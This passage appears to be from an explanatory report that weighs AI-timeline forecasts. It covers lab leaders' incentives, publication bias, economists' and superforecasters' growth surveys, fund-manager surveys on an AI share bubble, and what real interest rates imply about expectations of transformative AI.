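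Some of the evidence for this comes from timing. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan in which it expects AI to be doing a substantial part of its research by March 2028. In *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), 新智元 notes that the company confidentially filed for a share listing the same day and doubts that this was a coincidence. But OpenAI had already announced the March 2028 goal in October 2025, so it did not invent the date for the filing. A company that believed its own forecast would also want to publicise it when investors were paying attention.

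The failed forecasts are slightly more informative. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and judged one correct. Three of the four misses came from company heads, who predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would be smarter than any human (Musk), write 90% of code (Amodei) and join the workforce as agents (Altman). These forecasts were too early, as the incentive argument predicts. Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete was also too early, although he was not raising money for radiology software. The site also picks the most attention-getting predictions, and its grades depend on interpretation. Altman, for example, had written in mid-2025 that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had already arrived.

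Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little progress. Things the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a reputation at stake too. If he is right, the leaders do exaggerate, but far too little to explain the gap between a forecast of three years and one of twenty. However, near-term claims may be a poor guide to how much people exaggerate about AGI, because the public can check near-term claims sooner.

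Legg's record also counts against the argument. He has kept roughly the same date since DeepMind was a young start-up, through its purchase by Google and the boom that followed, so his forecast has not changed with anyone's need for money.

Murphy and colleagues point out that the vast majority of forecasts on the LEAP panel fall far short of what lab leaders say about imminent superintelligence. Company staff on the panel forecast much like the other experts, so working in the industry does not seem to be enough to produce very early dates. Company heads may give such dates because they need money or because they have seen unreleased models. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found an AI company. 80,000 Hours gives weight to all of these explanations and expects progress to be slower than the leaders say, but perhaps by only a few years.

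Some of what these leaders say could hurt their own sales. In September 2026 Amodei called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*. Altman said in December that governments would need to limit how far AI systems may go in improving themselves. These statements are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look, because calling a product dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise it. Amodei also gave up nothing by saying in 2024 that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book".

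Critics have incentives as well. LeCun's company will find it easier to raise money if investors doubt that language models can improve much further. Sutskever runs a small research company that has little chance against the hyperscalers if computing power is all that matters. Marcus has written books critical of the industry and has founded AI companies. An investor who bets against AI shares profits when others lose confidence in them.

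Having a motive doesn't make any of them wrong, and their past forecasts are better evidence than their motives. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". According to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people who saw the progress coming. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected AI to solve a problem of that class in about 2054.

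### Why quoted people are not a sample of the field

Published statements would lean toward early dates for AI even if every speaker were sincere. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People tend to state views that they think others don't share, and someone who expects AI within ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred.

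People who collect predictions can also introduce bias. Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. A similar bias can arise even when the collector makes no mistake. If ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, but the others probably won't, so their views will be missing from the data.

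Surveys suffer less from these problems because everyone gets the same question and most people answer anonymously. To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people. In one set of interviews, the median date given by AI researchers was 2062, compared with 2051 in similar public statements. For AGI researchers, the interviews gave a date two years earlier than the statements. Across all the comparisons, surveys gave dates very roughly a decade later than public statements, but the groups were small and not closely matched. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that six public predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic, while a larger survey from that period was not.

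Those comparisons date from before ChatGPT, when people who made bold predictions might have had a book to sell but were seldom raising billions of dollars. The bias among today's most quoted people could well be larger. Journalists mostly quote the heads of the biggest AI companies, which grew partly because their founders bet early on fast progress. Researchers who expected slower progress are more likely to work in a university or on something else, and journalists seldom ask them for predictions.

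## Economists' forecasts of growth and share prices

Many company leaders who expect AGI within a few years also expect it to transform the economy. Most economists expect a much smaller change, even when they assume that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The team came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

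The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. About 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the under-represented groups, but this changed the results only slightly.

### Growth if AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid

Respondents gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. An ability counts only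 if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. METR's 27-hour time horizon suggests that AI passed the slow scenario's threshold for software by November 2026, although freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Respondents also forecast growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, overall and under each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth, averaged over the five years up to each date. Growth has recently averaged 2.4%.

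| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2030, the economists' medians were 2.0% growth under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Weighting the three scenarios by their average probabilities gives

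0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%,

which is almost the same as the 2.5% that economists gave when asked directly. That figure is less cautious than it looks. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other institutions, and eight of them were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Small differences also add up. By 2050, the economists' forecasts for rapid progress imply an economy 25% larger than their overall forecasts do.

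Still, growth of 3.5% would be slower than the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and some researchers have discussed AI raising growth to about 30% a year. The economists' most common reason for expecting less was slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason for a modest forecast for 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, two decades after the assumed breakthrough, unless AI spreads as slowly as electricity did. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may also have drawn answers towards past growth rates by displaying them prominently.

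The median forecasts also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

Economists expected workers to get a smaller share of any extra output. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast is that labour's share of US output will fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, while the richest tenth of households' share of wealth will rise from 71% to 80%. The proportion of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% to 55%. Under slow progress it would still fall to 59%, mostly because the population is ageing, so AI accounts for about four of the seven points. Owners of capital would gain the share that labour loses, but those owners could be shareholders in AI companies or in the businesses that use AI.

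### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Economists and AI experts disagree much more about how rapid AI progress would affect the economy than about whether it will happen by 2030. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of AI experts put it between 5% and 20%. If rapid progress happens, the AI experts' median forecast for economic growth in 2050 was 1.8 percentage points higher than the economists'.

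Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among the economists. Much as LEAP did, they split the variation in forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. They then split each part by whether it concerned the scenario or the growth that would follow from it.

| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
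| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, about 98% of the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. The economists' raw answers show why. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, that difference changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points, because rapid progress adds about one point to growth compared with the other scenarios. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, a quarter expected growth of 2.9% or less and a quarter expected 4.5% or more, a gap of 1.6 points.

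The 98% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was. A quarter of them put its chance at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from "moderate" to "slow" lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points, and the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about effects. Counting it as disagreement about capability instead would raise capability's share of the disagreement from 2% to very roughly 10%. Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but say the written answers suggest it made little difference.

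The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He and Karger's team could both be right, about different people. Disagreement about capability matters little in Karger's sample because these economists expect even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth. Someone who thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 30% would expect almost four points more growth if they doubled its probability from 14% to 28%. The survey included few such people, and the variance calculation capped growth at 10%, so the survey can't show how much of the dispute between economists and the heads of AI companies is about capability.

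In February 2026, LEAP's panellists gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### The Clark Center's growth poll

The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, polls panels of prominent professors. Each member reads a statement, chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The centre then weights the answers by confidence:

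weighted share of an answer = total confidence of those who chose it / total confidence of everyone who answered

If four people agree with a confidence of 8 and six are uncertain with a confidence of 4, a simple count gives 40% agreement, while weighting by confidence gives 57% (32/56). Weighting gives more influence to people with firm opinions, who may or may not know more. Weighted "uncertain" answers are also hard to interpret, because a person can be very confident that nobody knows.

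In late 2025 the Clark Center asked its US and European economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. *AI and Growth* gives the weighted results.

| Panel | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The economists' answers depend heavily on how they interpret "substantially". The Clark Center's *Finance Panel* defines a substantial effect as one large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", so each economist has to choose a number. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with the statement, thought AI would more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Another economist could make the same forecast but disagree with the statement because half a point seems small. Daron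 Acemoglu disagreed with the statement, arguing that applications that could have a large effect "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations take time to adopt them.

The poll is therefore compatible with Karger's results. Karger's economists expect 2.5% growth, about half a point more than most official forecasts, and people would disagree about whether that difference is substantial.

### What an "uncertain" answer means

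Economists who answer "uncertain" to a poll question about growth may see a wide range of possible outcomes, so their answer shouldn't be read as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. The typical economist in Karger's study expected growth of 2.5% in 2030 but gave a 10% chance that it would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 4%. Someone with that forecast has a definite opinion but might still answer "uncertain".

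A poll on share prices drew an even higher proportion of "uncertain" answers. In early 2026 software shares fell sharply, partly after Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI displaces white-collar workers. The Clark Center then asked its finance professors whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would substantially reduce the current stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees. The Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed, again weighted by confidence.

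Of the 41 panellists, 36 answered, and the comments that the Clark Center published with the results suggest several reasons for choosing "uncertain":

- The answer may differ from firm to firm. Darrell Duffie distinguished firms that use white-collar services, whose costs would fall, from firms that sell them, which might lose demand.
- Nobody may be able to know yet. David Thesmar thought it impossible to tell whether AI will increase or reduce competition.
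- The question may not make sense to the person answering. John Cochrane was puzzled by it, because more productive workers should make a firm more valuable.

Robert Stambaugh's objection applies to any poll about future share prices. If markets are efficient, prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody should expect a large fall for any reason, including AI. A professor who believes this will reject every prediction of a crash, even if prices look strange to others.

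Respondents were all asked to assume that AI succeeds, so the 61% shouldn't be read as doubt about AI. The question was also about firms whose staff AI might replace, which means the figure isn't evidence about a bubble in AI companies' shares.

### Chief economists on AI shares

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed chief economists from the public and private sectors between 19 November and 3 December 2025. In its *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026), 52% expected AI-related US shares to fall over the next year, including 9% who expected a significant fall. Another 40% expected a rise, and 9% expected no change.

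The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices, Debt* (2026) reports that about four in five of the same economists expected AI to raise productivity in the US and China within two years. Many of those who expected US shares to fall must therefore have expected AI to raise productivity, so they probably doubted the share prices rather than the technology. More than two thirds of the economists expected AI-related shares in China to rise.

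The survey had no question about whether the shares were overpriced, which is a separate issue from whether they will fall within a year. Each economist chose only a direction, so one who saw a 55% chance of a small drop could give the same answer as one who was nearly certain of a large drop.

The majority was also very narrow. The published percentages fit a group of about 35, with 18 expecting a fall and 14 a rise. With one fewer expecting a fall, there would have been no majority. For a random sample of 35, the margin of error around 52% would be about 17 percentage points either way. The chief economists who answer the Forum's surveys are not a random sample, so the true error could be larger.

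Panels like this one and the Clark Center's are better at showing that experts have no consensus than at measuring which view has more support. Inviting prominent economists doesn't solve the problem that those who choose to answer may be unrepresentative. Karger's team invited every member of the Clark Center's US panel, along with Nobel laureates and other highly ranked economists, but only two of its 69 economists came from this well-known group. Eight hours of forecasting evidently attracts different people from a one-line poll. The close match between the Clark Center's US and European results is somewhat reassuring, although the two panels read much of the same research and could share its mistakes.

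Even detailed forecasts can depend on who is asked. The economists in Karger's study expected generative AI to assist with 10% of US working hours in 2030. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 18% when answering what appears to be the same question a few months earlier.

### AI as a concentrated risk

By September 2026, attention had turned to how much of the economy depended on AI. Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will grow from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Goldman thought this was normal for a major new technology, because spending on earlier ones had peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

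The Clark Center asked its finance professors whether the AI boom had left the economy and share prices substantially more exposed to one "concentrated source of tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very damaging loss. Steve Kaplan thought it probably had, but called the balance of risk and return "extremely favorable". Loretta Mester also agreed, because the hyperscalers now dominate share indices and have taken on more debt. Cochrane disagreed because he thinks the greatest dangers are events that hit many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises. Chicago Booth Review chose these replies for *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* to show a range of arguments, so they don't show how the whole panel divided.

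A companion question was whether financial risk increases substantially when suppliers such as Nvidia finance their own customers. Duffie agreed, saying that feedback between lenders and borrowers makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker disagreed, arguing that if a chipmaker lends to its customers and AI earns less than expected, the chipmaker bears the loss instead of banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey answered "uncertain". He was reminded of the telecoms equipment makers that lent to their customers in 1999, but noted that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow.

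In a Federal Reserve survey in November, 87% of respondents saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). People can call something a significant risk without thinking it will probably happen, so the 87% can't be compared with the 52% of chief economists who expected US AI shares to fall.

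Economists also disagree about how much damage a fall would do. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 74% thought that a significant drop in US AI shares would have widespread effects on the world economy, though 59% expected those effects to be short-lived. Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, argues that an AI bust probably wouldn't turn into a financial crisis like that of 2008. American households didn't increase their spending much as share prices rose, so he doesn't expect them to cut back dramatically if prices fall. He is nervous about the financial system, but is reassured most by the fact that everyone else is nervous too. He reasons that the worst crises start with assets that people had thought completely safe, which would make the jump from 50% to 87% mildly good news.

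## Fund managers' answers on overinvestment and a bubble

Bank of America's monthly Global Fund Manager Survey asks professional investors what they fear and what they hold, so their worries can be compared with their investments. The latest round, from 6 to 12 November 2026, had 169 respondents who together manage $461 billion. They most often named an AI bubble as the greatest danger to markets, and 52% expected an AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. But John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, also reports that only 3% predicted a recession and that managers still favoured technology shares.

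### Overweight holdings, tail risks and crowded trades

A manager is *overweight* technology if technology makes up more of their portfolio than of their benchmark, usually a share index that clients use to judge them. If technology is 30% of the index, a manager with 33% in technology is overweight and one with 25% is *underweight*, even though that is a quarter of their portfolio.

The *tail risk* question asks which unlikely but very damaging event worries managers most. The *most crowded trade* is the investment they think too many others have already made. Prices in a crowded trade can drop quickly if many owners try to sell together, because few buyers may be left. In July 2026 a record 82% of managers named "long semiconductors", which means owning chip shares in the hope that they will rise. That had fallen to 53% by August, according to 许 in *美银全球基金经理调查：债市失控已升至第二大尾部风险，仅次于AI泡沫*. Neither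 figure shows how many respondents owned chip shares themselves.

### How to read a net percentage

Bank of America reports many answers as a *net percentage*, the share of respondents giving one answer minus the share giving the opposite. If 50% of managers say companies are overinvesting, 12% say they are underinvesting and the rest say investment is about right or don't know, the net percentage is 50 − 12 = 38. It would also be 38 if the shares were 38% and 0%, or 65% and 27%.

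The actual November result was 38%. John describes it as the share of investors who believe companies are overinvesting, but Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) gives it as a net percentage. If it is net, the share who said "overinvesting" was probably higher than 38% and may have been a majority.

News reports also differ on what the survey question covers. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) describes the 38% as managers who think companies are overinvesting in AI, but John and Eastmoney refer to company investment in general. The general version is more likely, because the series goes back to 2005, long before anyone worried about AI data centres. Most managers probably have AI in mind when they answer today, but the figure also includes any who are worried about other spending.

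The net overweight in technology fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. This figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. As Eastmoney points out, it isn't the percentage of portfolios held in technology. In a group of 169 managers, the 25-point drop could mean that about 42 went from overweight to neutral, or that about 21 went from overweight to underweight, since that change counts twice. The drop doesn't show how much any of them sold.

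To explain the drop, some managers must have sold technology shares, or different people must have answered. Falling share prices can't easily explain it, because they shrink technology as a proportion of both the index and the portfolio, so an overweight manager who does nothing normally stays overweight.

Chance can also move a net percentage from month to month. If p is the share giving one answer, q the share giving the opposite answer and n the number of respondents, then for a random sample

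standard error = √([p + q − (p − q)²] / n)

With 50%, 12% and 169 respondents, the formula gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Chance could produce a change of around 15 points between two samples of this size, so the 25-point drop in the technology overweight is probably real. Fund managers who answer surveys aren't a random sample, but if many of them answer every month, changes over time are more reliable than the formula suggests.

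Reports differ on the number of respondents. EconoTimes notes that one news service counted 193 panellists with $526 billion, while the figures elsewhere were 169 and $461 billion. Perhaps some people answered only part of the questionnaire.

### From October 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025, 54% of the managers said AI shares were in a bubble. By February 2026 they were almost evenly split, with 44% saying yes and 45% saying no. Cingari (2026) reports in *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* that nearly a third of managers in the same survey said companies were overinvesting, which was then the highest reading on record. Many managers seem to judge share prices and company spending separately, as Landoni and Wang recommend.

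| 2026 survey | Respondents and assets | AI bubble named top tail risk | Net overweight in shares | Cash held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 190, $512 billion | 25% | | 3.4% |
| August | 203, $581 billion | 32% | 56% | 3.5% |
| October | | 23% | 44% | 3.9% |
| November | 169, $461 billion | 34% | 41% | 3.6% |

In February, Bank of America called the fund managers it surveyed "uber-bullish". Their low cash holdings made them the most optimistic since June 2021, as Baxter (2026) reports in *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns*. They became more confident over the summer. In August the net overweight in shares was the highest since November 2021, and 71% expected no AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut in 2026, up from 61% in July. They still ranked an AI bubble as the top tail risk in both months.

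Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share of managers expecting a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months rose from 30% in October to 52% in November. In August, at most 29% could have expected a cut, but that question covered only the rest of the year, so it isn't directly comparable.

Managers who expect a cut also do not necessarily fear it. In November, 42% of managers wanted companies to use their cash to strengthen their balance sheets, 33% wanted them to return it to shareholders and 16% wanted them to invest more. The 16% was the lowest since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). A hyperscaler that spends less keeps more cash, which could help its shares, but its suppliers lose sales. The 52% is therefore not a clear forecast for AI shares as a whole.

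Managers have also become more worried about how companies pay for the spending. In February, 43% thought private equity or private credit was the most likely source of a credit event, such as a default that spreads through the financial system, and 30% chose hyperscaler capex. In November, 38% chose hyperscaler bonds and 30% chose private credit. The comparison is inexact because the wording changed from "capex" to "bonds", but the share of managers who said companies had too much debt, minus the share who said the opposite, had already risen from 7% in July to 19% in August.

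### Naming a risk is not forecasting it

The 34% who named an AI bubble as the top tail risk in November were ranking it above other dangers, not saying that a bubble existed or would burst. In February, 44% of managers thought AI shares were in a bubble but only 25% named one as the top tail risk, so many who believed in a bubble must have been more worried about something else.

A ranking of risks can also change while opinions about AI stay the same. If a manager sees a 10% chance of an AI crash and an 8% chance of a disorderly rise in bond yields, and thinks both would do similar damage, they will name AI as the bigger risk. If their estimate for bonds then rises to 12%, they will name bonds instead, even though their estimate for AI is still 10%.

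Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) reports that a third of managers named bond yields as the biggest tail risk in September 2026. Kommersant puts the share at 31% to 33% in September and October, and 13% in November. Some of the 11-point rise in the share choosing the AI answer between October and November could therefore have come from managers who had become less worried about bonds. The change in expected capex and the cut in technology holdings are better evidence that managers had become more cautious about AI itself.

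The 34% may also understate concern about AI, because another 31% of managers chose a credit event at an AI hyperscaler. If each manager gave one answer, about two thirds named an AI-related risk. But EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) is right that these answers record managers' views and do not show that a bubble exists.

### Surveys by Deutsche Bank, Bloomberg and the Federal Reserve

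In December 2025 Deutsche Bank published a survey in which 57% of 440 respondents chose a plunge in technology valuations or fading enthusiasm for AI as a risk to markets in 2026. Respondents could choose up to three risks, according to *Will There Be a Stock Market Crash This Year?* in The Trumpet. The Trumpet is a religious magazine and may not be a reliable source on bank surveys, but the percentages confirm that respondents could choose more than one risk. Another 27% chose aggressive interest rate cuts under a new head of the Federal Reserve, 21% chose higher bond yields and 15% chose unexpected rate rises, which brings the total for these four answers to 120%. The survey therefore doesn't show that a majority considered AI the main risk, although commentators often describe it that way. Wong, a columnist in Hong Kong, called it the "single greatest risk" for 57% of respondents.

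Surveys that allow one answer give much lower figures. *Your biggest fears for 2026*, from the Dutch bank ING, reports that 26% of a webinar audience chose the AI bubble bursting as the year's biggest risk. That is close to the 25% in Bank of America's February survey. The three audiences differ, but the number of permitted answers could account for most of the gap between 26% and 57%.

Deutsche Bank's respondents were also fairly optimistic about returns. On average they expected the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to return 6.9% in 2026, their most optimistic forecast in four years, according to Saifutdinova, in *AI bubble and sharp rate cuts*. An average like that leaves room for a serious crash. A 20% chance of a 30% fall and an 80% chance of a 16% rise, for example, give an expected return of

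0.2 × (−30%) + 0.8 × 16% = 6.8%.

For retirement portfolios, 71% of respondents preferred US shares outside the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology companies. Fear about AI share prices may have influenced that choice, but the figure had not changed since July 2024. Saifutdinova calls the respondents asset managers, while the OECD's *Deutsche Bank Survey Flags AI Bubble as Top 2026 Market Risk* (2025) calls them finance professionals. If many were analysts or economists, their answers are less useful for comparing what investors fear with what they own.

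In October 2026, wealthy private clients polled by Deutsche Bank saw rising interest rates and bond yields as the biggest threat to world growth, according to Reuters' *Wealthy investors view rates and yields as the biggest growth risk* (2026). Fund managers surveyed by Bank of America also ranked bond yields first that month. Deutsche Bank's *CIO Survey 2026* reports that private clients have consistently picked AI as the top investment theme for 2026, although their views on the main risks vary by region.

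Bloomberg's Markets Pulse survey polled 149 people between 29 September and 8 October 2025. More than two thirds thought AI would keep lifting company results, and about as many thought the returns did not justify the amount companies were spending, according to Bloomberg's *Companies Overpaying for AI Add to Bubble Risks* (2025). At least a third of respondents must therefore have held both views. The two are compatible because AI can raise profits across the economy by less than it costs to build, and the companies that benefit may not be the ones paying for it.

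In the Federal Reserve's November survey of its contacts in financial markets, 87% saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability. Respondents can name several risks, so the 87% is more comparable to Deutsche Bank's 57% than to Bank of America's 34%. The survey usually covers about two dozen people. If 23 answered, 87% means 20 of them, and the rise since spring came from roughly eight people, which is still a big change for such a small panel.

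### Why managers hold shares that worry them

Bank of America's published totals don't link each manager's answers across questions, so they can't prove that any individual is betting on shares he or she considers dangerous, even if they seem to show this. Suppose 44% of managers are overweight technology and 7% are underweight, for a net overweight of 37%. In a group split like February's, all the overweight managers could be among the 45% who think there is no bubble, and the apparent contradiction would then be a disagreement between two groups of managers.

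Some managers probably do own shares that they think are overpriced, and this can be rational because prices may keep rising before they fall. Imagine a manager who sees a 15% chance that AI shares will halve over the next year and an 85% chance that they will rise by 20%. The expected return is

0.85 × 20% − 0.15 × 50% = 9.5%.

If cash pays 4%, the manager expects to do better by keeping the shares, and this holds as long as the chance of a crash is below about 23%. A manager who is sure that a crash will come eventually might still make the same decision this year. But the plan depends on selling in time, and managers can't all sell before the crash, because somebody has to buy from them.

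Clients judge managers against an index, which adds to the pressure to hold AI shares. Suppose technology is 35% of the index and a cautious manager holds 25%. If technology rises by 30% and everything else by 5%, the index returns 13.75% and the manager 11.25%. Clients who see that gap two years running may leave before any crash proves the manager right. Michael Burry's experience with his fund shows how hard it is to stick to a valuation the market doesn't share. Staying close to the index may therefore be sensible for managers even when it is bad for their clients.

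A manager who thinks hyperscalers are wasting money can also have a reason to hold chip shares, because hyperscalers' capex is revenue for their suppliers and chipmakers can earn good profits while the spending lasts. The manager loses that reason once they expect capex cuts. The November survey fits this explanation, since managers reduced their technology holdings in the same month that most of them came to expect a cut. But technology shares had also been falling, and managers may simply have sold because prices fell.

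Managers can worry about an AI crash without expecting a recession, which may explain the low recession figure. If every manager saw a 20% chance of an AI crash and a 40% chance that a crash would cause a recession, they would put the risk of a recession from this source at only 8%, so all of them could say they did not expect one. A manager can also expect an AI crash to hurt shareholders without doing much harm to the rest of the economy, which is close to Furman's view.

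Some investors acted on their concerns. Eastmoney reports that the hedge fund Third Point cut its holdings in chipmakers, hyperscalers and companies connected with data centres. The bank Standard Chartered reduced its recommended holdings of chip shares in early October and of shares in general about three weeks later, but by mid-November it was already looking for short-term opportunities in US technology again. Other investors were still buying, and technology funds took in a net $2.6 billion in the week to 11 November. That figure measures customers' deposits minus their withdrawals, so it can rise while the managers in Bank of America's survey are cutting back.

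Bank of America treats its respondents' confidence as a warning. Its rule is to sell shares when managers' average cash holding is 4% or less, because people who have already invested nearly all their money can't buy much more. Michael Hartnett, the strategist who runs the survey, said in November that euphoria about AI was over but that investors were not yet frightened enough for him to recommend buying. In the past, the best time to buy technology shares was after managers had become underweight, and in November they were still overweight. But cash was below 4% in all four surveys in the table above, from February to November, so the rule may identify an overconfident market but be little use for predicting when it will fall.

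## What bond yields and share prices imply

Anyone who expects AI to make the world much richer, or to end it, has less reason to save. If enough investors thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Some economists therefore use long-term interest rates to estimate when investors expect transformative AI. Share prices are harder to use because they also depend on which companies will profit.

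### From growth forecasts to interest rates

The *real interest rate* is what a lender earns after inflation. Economists commonly explain the long-term rate with a formula such as

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected yearly growth in consumption, v is the variance of that growth, and m is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that makes money useless. The constant σ measures how much people want to even out their living standards over time. People who expect to be rich later don't gain much from an extra dollar then, so they lend only at a higher rate. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate because people save as a precaution.

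Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and there is no uncertainty or catastrophe risk. With growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If investors come to expect growth of 10%, the real rate rises to 11%. If they are also unsure about growth, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the uncertainty term lowers the rate by 2 points, to 9%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 10%.

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the growth part of this formula to argue against short timelines. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. If AI raised growth from 2% to 30%, their version of the formula would put real rates at 31%. But the 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. They concluded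 that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew this could profit by betting on higher rates.

They also found that in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Based on that pattern, the US ten-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year. They warn against taking this figure seriously, because the periods overlap and the four economies move together. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) added inflation forecasts from 89 countries and found a similar link between expected growth and real rates.

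### How much low rates can rule out

The argument is strong against near-certainty that AI will soon transform the economy, but much weaker against a moderate chance. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that consumption will grow by 10% a year for 30 years and an 80% chance that growth will stay at 2%. Expected growth is 3.6%, which seems to imply a real rate of 4.6%. But a bond payment is worth little to people who have become rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the world where they haven't. With the same ρ and σ as before, the 30-year rate is

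r = 1% − (1/30) × ln(0.2 × e<sup>−3</sup> + 0.8 × e<sup>−0.6</sup>) ≈ 3.7%,

which is only 0.7 points higher than with no AI boom at all. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would add about the same. Many other things can move a 30-year rate by 0.7 points, so nobody could confidently detect such a belief in bond prices.

Shorter-term bonds are more informative about shorter timelines. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add 2.2 percentage points to a ten-year rate, because the same risk is spread over ten years instead of thirty. This helps explain why Chow and colleagues were most confident that markets rejected timelines of ten years or less.

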